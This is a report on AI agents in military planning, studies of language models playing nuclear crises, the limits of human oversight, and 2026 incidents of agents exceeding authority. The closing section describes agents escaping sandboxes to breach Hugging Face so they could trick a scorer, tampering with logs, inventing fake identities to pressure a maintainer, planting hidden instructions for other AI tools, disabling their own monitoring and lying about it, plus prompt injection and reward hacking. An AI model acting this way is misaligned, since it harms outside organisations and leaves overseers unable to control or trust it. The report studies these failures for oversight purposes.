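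DASH 3 produced the most impressive result. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's official account, reported the 97% for the best of seven tools and the 48%, apparently, for people in general. Comparing the best tool with a typical crew makes the gap look larger than it would be for a typical tool.

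In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave some other reasons for the gap. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot some of what they had read, while the software still had all of it. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed.

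The Air Force judged the options itself. In its public accounts, it doesn't explain what made an option "viable and tactically valid", how many options it scored, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. If people wrote only 25 options and 12 were viable, for example, their true rate of viable options could easily be anywhere from 30% to 67%. The best tool would still be well ahead, but by an uncertain margin.

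In the Air Force's scheme, drafting these options is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, got each right 97% of the time and never caught its own errors, only about 67% of the plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³). Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

It is unclear how much of this is evidence about AI agents. The Air Force hasn't said which tools used language models, and *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) calls them "artificial intelligence and automation software services". Some were probably more conventional programs that search through combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes. Such a program can be very useful, but its success is weak evidence that a language-model agent could do the same job.

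The published accounts also mention no live opponent reacting to the plans and no jammed or falsified data. In DASH 3, the organisers added bad weather by hand because their simulation couldn't fully include it. An enemy that plants decoys would be a much harder test.

The 2026 experiments were more realistic, but the Air Force has published less about their results. The MASH figure in the table is one captain's estimate. He compared his team's output with its output a week earlier, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The U.S. Air Force's July experiment, also in Las Vegas, included logistics and rules of engagement that changed as the crews worked. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no speed or accuracy figures for it.

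### The claim that planning is 36% faster

In mission analysis, staff work out what their orders require, what the enemy might do and what could go wrong. Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (6 October 2026) relayed a claim that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent testing, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It attributed the claim to Breaking Defense and the testing to "a leading defense research organization", which it did not name. The same item describes a new e-book from Scale AI, which is building the Thunderforge planning system, so the claim may have started as marketing.

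The study doesn't seem to be publicly available. Without it, outsiders can't tell how many teams took part, which tools they used or who judged the work. The figure is plausible, because finishing in 36% less time is a much smaller gain than the Air Force reports for its narrower tasks. A team that normally needs five hours would finish an hour and 48 minutes sooner.

A published test of mission analysis found a larger time saving, but it was a single trial. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, where Weist teaches and Kepley studies. Fourteen students did the analysis in the ordinary way in about five hours, which is about 70 hours of staff time. Two others used agents built with Palantir's software and finished in two hours, including an hour to set up the agents, which is four hours of staff time.

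The agents' briefing reached "60% equivalence" with the students' briefing, or 90% excluding slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. It also lacked elements such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley blame on gaps in the instructions. The missing risk assessments probably matter more than the missing diagrams, because a commander who isn't told the risks might approve a bad plan.

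"Equivalence" is also an odd measure of quality, since a perfect score meant an exact match with the students' work. An agent that noticed a danger the students had missed would lose marks for it. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. They don't say who did the scoring.

### Language models as national leaders

A battle manager can produce a viable plan that no sensible government would choose. Researchers have studied how language models judge whether to use such a plan mainly by having them play countries or advise their leaders.

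In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations where copies of one model controlled eight invented countries. The researchers scored each action by how escalatory it was. Most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than 200 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed considerably overall, but the models could be more aggressive. The models also barely changed their behaviour when the researchers described all the human players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths. These models are now several generations old.

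Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option for escalation but showed the models only written descriptions.

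In 95% of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes putting forces on alert and making threats. Battlefield use of nuclear weapons was less common, though still frequent. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that represented accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen very escalatory actions, but not all-out nuclear war.

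Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 short scenarios, asked eight models to pick from a fixed list of actions, and repeated every question five times. In total, they collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

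The answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get very different advice. Jensen helped to popularise the term "agentic warfare", and several of his co-authors work for Scale AI, which sells military AI. The finding is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

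### How much the scenario matters

Three of these recent experiments used GPT-5.2, with very different results. The model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment and used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), it launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition.

Part of the difference comes from counting games in which a model used nuclear weapons instead of counting individual answers. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 27% of games of that length. The rest of the difference probably has more to do with the situations the models were given. Touchent framed the decision as a move in a board game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win,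 gave it an opponent that couldn't retaliate, and didn't mention civilians. A model that launches under these conditions may just be trying to play the game well.

Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. With the same English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference might reflect the two countries' actual policies rather than a bias.

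Role-play weakens some of Payne's conclusions. He describes Gemini as a "madman" that cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, but his game describes one of its two national leaders as unpredictable. Some of what looks like a model's personality may come from playing its assigned role. The limited choices in Jensen and colleagues' test could also mislead. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, and each time proposed to cooperate under certain conditions.

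Models have nothing at stake in these tests, but officers don't risk their lives in war games either, and armed forces still learn from them. Human players sometimes escalate as well. Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon war game involving senior officials, ended in a general nuclear war. But the political scientist Reid Pauly reviewed American war games from the early Cold War and found that experienced players were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Of the studies here, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues put people and models through the same crisis, so the others can't show that models escalate more than people would.

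Payne has published his code, but nobody seems to have directly replicated his study. Across the separate studies, though, models differ from one another and a model's behaviour depends on its instructions. A model's recommendation about force is therefore unreliable without separate checks, but these findings are not enough to predict what a particular military system would recommend in a real crisis.

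### Does deciding faster win wars?

The American military's Joint Warfighting Concept holds that the force that out-thinks its opponent and decides faster wins, according to Newsroom America. This idea owes a lot to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster acts on newer information, while its opponent responds to a situation that has already changed. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center presents faster planning as a deterrent. It quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, saying in 2023 that AI could make commanders' decisions quicker and better.

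Sometimes a few hours do matter. Suppose the enemy trucks by the river are carrying bridge parts, and the crossing will start in six hours. The headquarters needs five hours to make a plan, and its guns need two hours to move into range, so they arrive an hour late. If agents cut the planning to two hours, the guns are ready two hours before the crossing. In missile defence and network defence, the margin may be seconds.

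But if the guns are ten hours away, they will be late even if planning takes no time. Faster planning also can't help a battery that has run out of shells. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and delivered about half of them by the deadline. A large American aid package then took about six months to get from the president's request to his signature, while Ukrainian gunners rationed their fire. Agents might have helped them use their remaining shells better, but faster planning couldn't have produced more shells or won more votes in Congress.

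Speed can also be dangerous when both sides have it. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that the United States would attack any Soviet missile site that shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. On 27 October a missile shot one down, but Kennedy decided to wait. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the nuclear missiles from Cuba. If a fast system had carried out the agreed attack at once, Khrushchev would have had much less chance to back down.

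Suppose two armies each need 12 hours to respond to an attack, and their governments need an hour to agree on a message and send it. The message arrives well before the next attack. If agents cut the response time to ten minutes, the armies can exchange six attacks before the message arrives. Payne cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

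Financial markets have had a similar problem. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An exchange then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. An exchange can make all its traders pause, but no one has that authority over two armies at war.

Payne's games give some reason to worry about time pressure. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadline limited the number of turns rather than the time the model had to think, and the deadline games also had different storylines, so this doesn't directly test fast decisions. The games also included accidental escalations, which are perhaps more relevant. These happened in 86% of the games, and only the side responsible knew they were unintended.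 A real government in that position would need time to explain the accident, and the other side would need time to decide whether to believe it.

But if software drafts options in one minute instead of 19, a commander could use the other 18 minutes to question them rather than decide sooner. Whether she does will depend partly on how she thinks the enemy is using the time it saves.

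## How does human oversight change?

When agents work faster than people can check, oversight tends to shift from approving each action to checking samples, handling exceptions and watching totals. Some laws and policies require a person to review what AI does, and others require that people be able to oversee it effectively. None of the laws and policies discussed here specifies how many errors the person must catch.

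### Thirty reviewers or eighteen seconds

Suppose a benefits agency's agents make 600 recommendations an hour, and a person needs three minutes to check each one properly. Checking an hour of the agents' work takes 1,800 minutes, so the agency needs 30 reviewers. If it has only three, they have 18 seconds for each recommendation, which is enough time to read the recommendation but not the file behind it.

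The agency could slow the agents down to 60 recommendations an hour, which three people can check properly, but it would lose 90% of the output. The loss is large if each recommendation is about a different person waiting for money, and small if most of the output isn't needed, as when the Air Force's planning tools drafted about 300 options for a single problem.

Hiring 27 more reviewers would maintain the output but give up much of the staff savings. If a caseworker needs six minutes to handle a case without an agent, 600 cases an hour would take 60 people, so using 30 reviewers would still halve the staff. If she needs only three minutes, the agents would save no staff. The agency would also have to find 27 people who know the work well enough to spot mistakes.

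The three reviewers could instead check a random sample of 60 cases an hour. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 12 errors an hour, and the sample would catch about one of them. Over a few weeks it would give a good estimate of the error rate, but it wouldn't help most of the people whose cases went wrong. Checking the riskiest cases would be better. If half the errors are in the riskiest tenth, the reviewers could catch six an hour, but they would never see the cases ranked as less risky.

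Finally, the agency could let the agents act at once and have people review the cases later. Nobody would have to wait for a reviewer, but the amount to review would stay the same. The backlog would grow by 540 cases an hour. After an eight-hour day it would have grown by 4,320 cases, which would take the three reviewers another nine days to clear. Reviewing later therefore helps mainly when busy periods alternate with quiet ones, and when someone can still reverse the action. Software can also monitor agents and pass suspicious actions to people, but those people then depend on the software to recognise which actions are suspicious.

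If the agency does none of these things, it has in effect chosen 18 seconds.

### What happened to review at a software company

Software development offers some of the best data on this problem because companies record who reviewed each change. A developer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague usually reviews it before someone merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The developers weren't assigned AI at random, and the study's more cautious estimate is that AI use accounts for a rise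 to about 1.5 times the baseline.

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline because it also had more developers. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times the baseline, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

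People reviewed many more pull requests, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

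Despite this, the company's measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 91% of pull requests before and 85% at the end, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps much of the lost review had not been catching serious errors. But a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, so less review could keep reverts low even as the code gets worse. He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain.

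Human review at the company apparently thinned because there was more code to review overall, and reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI's work in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

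Other evidence also suggests that people review a smaller share of work when there is more of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared after the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. For "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

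It is less clear whether AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, but He and colleagues found no increase. Reviewers also increasingly use AI. In a developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand changes or guide their review. Using AI this way saves time but makes the human check less independent.

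### Automation bias

Even reviewers with plenty of time can show automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should make them reject it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, rely on AI in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

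Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while people who know more understand its limits. People also switched more often when the task was harder, and less often when they had done well in practice rounds. But switching measures reliance rather than error, since some of the advice was right.

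In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

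This shows that some groups resist bad advice better than others, but it is weaker evidence that military training is the reason. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance. The difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets had volunteered and took the test three years later than the public.

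The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration. But the description in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a vendor's exaggerated claims about testing might mislead the same cadets.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust of AI. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

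Neither experiment asked anyone to check hundreds of cases in a shift. That matters because people are more prone to automation bias when a system is consistently accurate, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. Suppose an agent gets 10% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of cases end up wrong. If a better agent gets only 2% wrong, but its reviewers rarely see a mistake and catch just 30% of them, 1.4% of cases still end up wrong. The better agent makes 80% fewer errors, but the agency's final error rate falls by only 30%.

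### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. In London, for example, police officers judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

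Green thinks these policies then make flawed systems seem acceptable. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of claims, and a new algorithm would wrongly refuse 10%. The legislature would normally reject the algorithm, but approves it once the agency promises that a person will review every refusal. If the reviewers catch one error in five, the agency still wrongly refuses 8% of claims, so the promise of review has left claimants worse off. The agency and its supplier can also blame the reviewer who signed a wrongful refusal.

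Kahn and colleagues' results partly counter Green's argument. If some people are much better than others at resisting wrong advice, an agency may be able to select or train good reviewers. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of his other evidence concerns risk scores, which give a reviewer little to examine, whereas an agent can show the documents it used.

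These are good reasons to think that human review can work, but an agency would still have to show that its own reviewers catch errors. Green similarly proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency be required to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that human oversight of it works, and then get public approval.

### Moving commanders from in to on the loop

Writing for Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) argue in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that close human review is a weakness in war, because reviewing every packet of data by hand creates "a fatal bottleneck". They want commanders on the loop, setting goals and supervising the agents' reasoning. They compare the resulting advantage to making three moves in chess for each of the opponent's.

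This argument is persuasive for missile defence and for sorting sensor data, where people can't keep up. People in the loop can also make deadly mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected correct information from the ship's Aegis system.

But commanders already rely on their staffs to filter data for them. Agents could take over much of that filtering while the commander still approves each strike. Extra moves in chess also help only if they are good, and someone who supervises 600 actions an hour has six seconds to check each one. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three British and American airmen. The system's automated tracking and identification had failed, and the units were used to relying on its automatic settings.

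A commander on the loop could also have to answer for strikes that she had no time to examine. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. For now, the Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

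### One task at a time

Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks and attacks those of enemies, is gradually handing over authority to AI agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for a few jobs, such as data engineering. It has since mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents. For each task, staff ask whether the agent can do it alone or a person should check its work. They watch the results, retrain the agent if necessary, and expand its autonomy as it improves, MeriTalk reported.

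The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said all of the work still had a human in the loop in October. He also said every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. But a daily check wouldn't keep a human in the loop for an agent that disconnects computers overnight.

Releasing tasks one by one seems sensible, because the command can learn from easy tasks before it risks harder ones. But Eubank didn't say how well an agent must perform before it can work alone, and a clean record can be misleading when errors are rare. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The command would need to see about 30,000 flawless tasks to be similarly confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. Even that record might not predict how the agent would perform when an attacker tries something new, or after an update to the model.

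### What the rules require

The table compares four sets of rules, one still a draft. They differ on whether a person must approve the AI's actions and whether human oversight must be effective.

| Rule | Must a person approve? | Must the oversight be effective? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Generally no | Yes, but with no minimum standard | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
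| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | No | It must allow "appropriate" human judgement | In force; update ordered in June 2026 |
| Pentagon instruction on AI-written software | Yes, for changes that affect security or safety | Review must be about as rigorous as for human-written code | In force since September 2026 |
| UN draft text on autonomous weapons | Still under negotiation | It would ask states to reduce automation bias | Not binding |

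Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring effective human oversight. It covers high-risk AI systems, including those that assess claims for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, two people must usually confirm a match separately.

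Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum review time, but an agency that gave its reviewers 18 seconds per case would struggle to argue that they were overseeing the system effectively. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

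Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Depending on the weapon, this could mean approving each target or just deciding when to switch on a missile-defence system, though the directive is often mistaken for a rule that a person must approve every shot. The directive excludes cyber tools, so it doesn't cover Army Cyber Command's agents. NDTV reported that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so.

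The Pentagon's rules for its own programmers are stricter about human approval than its rules for weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. A programmer may therefore need a colleague's approval to use AI-generated code in a weapon's safety feature, even if the weapon can lawfully fire without anyone approving the shot.

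A UN group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017. Campaigners want a requirement of "meaningful human control", and Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban. Kahn and colleagues report that the group's provisional text from May 2025 would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. By mid-2026, the group had not produced a treaty.

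### What supervisors need

The benefits agency's three reviewers could do a good job if fewer cases reached them. If the agency let the agents settle 540 small, reversible cases an hour and sent the 60 most serious to the reviewers, each reviewer would have three minutes per case. The agency would need a fourth person to check samples of the other 540. The software should enforce this limit on the agents' authority, since an agent that misunderstands a case may also misjudge how serious it is.

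For each case, the reviewer needs the agent's explanation and a log of the documents it read and the actions it took. The log should also record which version of the model was running, so that staff can trace a sudden rise in errors to an update. The Pentagon's software instruction already requires teams to keep records of models and versions.

Reviewers need a tested way to stop the agents. Stopping them can also do harm, if it leaves a batch of payments half sent or leaves three people to handle 600 cases an hour. The agency could find such problems by switching the agents off on a normal working day, before it has to do so in an emergency.

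Companies can easily promise time for review and then lose it as output grows. He and colleagues advise them to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

People get worse at work they no longer do. Reviewers could handle one case in 20 from the beginning, without seeing the agent's recommendation. This would keep them in practice and give the agency an independent answer to compare with the agent's. The agency could also plant errors to find out how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers catch only 12 of 40 planted errors, the agency shouldn't count their approval as much of a safeguard.

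Finally, reviewers must be free to refuse. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of explanation, they will approve too many cases, especially if their manager counts cases per hour. The agency should make approving and refusing about equally easy, and protect staff who stop an agent in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Reviewers also need to be able to raise objections with someone outside their own management, since managers can ignore objections, as Robodebt's did.

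## What happens when agents exceed their authority?

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, invented people to pressure a programmer, and turned off software that was monitoring them. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Most were being tested, often without the safeguards that customers' agents have, so the cases don't show how often an office's own agents would do the same. But they are good evidence that instructions alone won't keep an agent within its authorised scope.

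### How an agent differs from an employee

The shop agents that gave unwise discounts misused authority they had, but an agent can also take authority that nobody gave it. Suppose a payments office tells a clerk to settle a supplier's bill by Friday, but the only manager who can approve it is on holiday. The clerk will probably ring someone or miss the deadline. She won't log in with the manager's password, even if no rule mentions it, because she knows it would be wrong and could get her fired. An agent that finds the password in an old email might use it, because that gets the bill paid. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

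Training can encourage agents to exceed their authority. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and a model that cheats without being caught earns the same reward as one that does the task properly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more common during one training run for a research model, and that the training then reinforced it.

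Outsiders can also plant instructions in the documents an agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives both its employer's orders and those documents as text, and it can't always tell them apart. Fraudsters already fool some clerks by sending invoices with false bank details. An agent might also obey a line that no clerk would, such as small print telling it to ignore its payment limit. A fraudster can get that line in front of the agent without a password, because a payments office accepts invoices from almost anyone.

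Because copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes, one sentence planted by an attacker could mislead all of them in the same morning. A limit of €1,000 per payment would cap the loss from each bad payment, but 5,000 such payments could still lose up to €5 million.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access. The agents got round these restrictions, set up a message board on one of OpenAI's internal services, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

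METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The agents' main aim was to pass the test. Each had to find a hidden answer by exploiting a weakness in a program, but within four hours they had found a way to work out the answers without using the weakness. From a published paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't help them.

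This account of the motive relies on the agents' written reasoning, which can omit what influenced a model, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with hints. But the account is consistent with what the agents did, including their attempts to tamper with logs.

The tasks were also very hard. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An office could create similar pressure by telling an agent to collect every overdue bill by the end of the month, including those owed by bankrupt customers.

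Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that it should not harm outside systems, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued. The message had the same effect as a planted instruction, but came from a fellow agent. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of a model therefore don't always fail together, but more than half of those on the board joined this attack.

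OpenAI missed several chances to stop it. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how serious this was. They repaired the service and let the tests resume. California later alleged that staff had also mistaken an alert on 27 June for normal test activity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

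Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents the next day, about nine days after the main break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

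### Tests that reached real organisations

The breach led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet (Defense One, 2026). In each, the model had permission to attack a simulated network and believed from its instructions that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. According to PBS, the models got into three real organisations' systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

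The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, found all three incidents within a day, and notified the organisations on 27 July.

These models made a different kind of error from OpenAI's agents. They had false information about where they were, and the test required roughly what they did, which was to attack every system within reach. An ordinary company could cause a similar accident by telling an agent it is practising on a copy of the payroll when it is connected to the real one. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is not a useful failure rate, because a model in a properly isolated run could not have made this mistake.

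In a more troubling case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents had permission to attack certain simulated networks, and the prompt listed several systems as out of scope. But as OpenAI (2026) pointed out, the prompt didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

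AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left hidden instructions where it expected other AI tools to find them.

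AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on people being careful.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The gap may overstate the difference between the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so several of the nine runs may stem from a single failure. Mistakes in some prompts also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts.

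### Lapses in ordinary work

OpenAI's later disclosures include incidents in work closer to ordinary office tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that some of its agents left messages for one another on outside websites while looking up public statistics, and in doing so exposed a user's access key in a public log. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that other agents found freely available information from the American financial regulator and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions.

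In a more sensitive case, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Australia's national health data portal in June, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later announced, according to *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The article does not say when OpenAI learned of the access or told the government. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

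In October, two incidents occurred during OpenAI's everyday internal work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that turned off alerts to the security team while making a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and took this to cover the alerts. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't. In August, AISI had seen no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. The October incidents were much less serious than the ones AISI found, but they made that finding less reassuring.

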